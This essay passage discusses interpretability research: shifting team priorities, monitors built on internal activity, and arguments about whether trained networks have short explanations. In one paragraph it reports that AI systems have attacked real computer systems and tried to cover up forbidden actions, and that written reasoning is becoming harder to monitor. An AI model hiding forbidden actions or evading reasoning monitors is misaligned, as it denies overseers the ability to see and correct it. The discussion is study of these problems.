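Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and that it would measure its progress by experiment. The team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). It was referring to large models that act as agents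 in complicated environments and reason at length before they act, which is far more complex than naming the capital of Texas.

Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going well enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

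Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to the difficulty of a full account. Developers have mostly monitored their models by reading their written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and this behavior needs to be explained.

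The change of direction is therefore only moderate evidence that a full account is out of reach. A team that expected to succeed in ten years might still put the work aside for a problem that is urgent today. But the change is better evidence than anything from the brain projects about how much access helps. These researchers had exact models, unlimited experiments and years to work, and they did not come close to explaining a whole model. They did answer some narrower questions, such as whether a model represented its situation as a test. The remaining members of the Human Brain Project took a similar view in 2023, preferring models built for a particular purpose to a complete replica.

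Soares had already raised a different problem with the slow pace of this research. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he accepts that people could probably work out what goes on inside AI systems eventually. But he expects developers with a partial understanding to learn how to make the systems more capable before they learn how to make them safe. If he is right, how long it takes to get from a complete model to an explanation matters as much as whether it is possible.

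### Whether there is a short explanation to find

The researchers may also have been looking for something that does not exist. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the fact that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People who build such networks understand the code and can teach it to students. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. (Kording is one of the two researchers who had studied the microprocessor.)

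They attribute the difference to the fact that some skills can be compressed into a few rules and others cannot. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Go has 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 choices at each. A rule that excluded half of them would barely help, since it would leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Generations of players have tried to put the game into books, largely without success. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would each help a little.

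Lillicrap and Kording think knowledge of the world is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns carry them and that one in a famous song is red. No principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Researchers have tried to shrink networks that recognise everyday images, but they could not easily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret.

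On this view, the short explanation of a trained network consists of its architecture, its training goal, its learning rule and a pointer to the data. Everything else in the network came from the world and is as complicated as the world. Lillicrap and Kording draw the same conclusion about brains and advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They reject comparing the brain to a gas, whose many atoms together obey simple laws of temperature and pressure. Atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

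If they are right, a perfect simulation of an adult brain would have been the wrong thing to build, because it would reproduce the part that has no short explanation. But their argument does not rule out explaining a trained network, and they say that understanding one may be possible.

Grokking is one reason to hope that trained networks can be explained. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that a network usually becomes simpler inside when it begins to get new examples right, as if it had replaced memorised cases with a rule. For example, one network does modular addition by means of angles. Its trigonometry explains how it adds, and nobody could have worked out that explanation from the learning rule. Lillicrap and Kording could fairly answer that modular addition, like noughts and crosses, is a simple task with a short solution. A language model also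 has to handle tasks without short solutions, so it may contain compact procedures for arithmetic and grammar alongside an enormous store of facts.

A store of facts can also be understood without being summarised. A dictionary cannot be summarised in a page, but anyone who knows how it is arranged can look up a word and see why it gives the answer it does. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one recognisable function, a language model might be partly like this, too large to summarise but understandable one part at a time. The method used on the Dallas prompt likewise explains one answer without summarising all the geographical information stored in the model.

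The recipe for training a network is also too general to answer many of the questions people ask. The same architecture, goal and learning rule can produce a model that says "apple" or, with different data, one that says "banana". A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested looking for the explanation in the data. If many training examples push the model towards "apple", and there is a sensible account of where those examples came from, that may be enough. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, mentioned work at Anthropic that traces a model's answers back to influential training examples. When researchers asked a model about AI seeking power, some of the influential examples were science fiction stories and discussions of AI safety. This kind of explanation fits Lillicrap and Kording's view well, because it treats the data as the source of the complexity and identifies only the part that mattered.

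Lillicrap and Kording also say that writing a powerful network without training it would prove them too pessimistic. A useful language for describing what trained networks do, at a level between the weights and the training recipe, would let programmers do this. Researchers can write networks this way for very small tasks, such as working out what fraction of the letters so far are "x", but nobody has written one that can hold a conversation.
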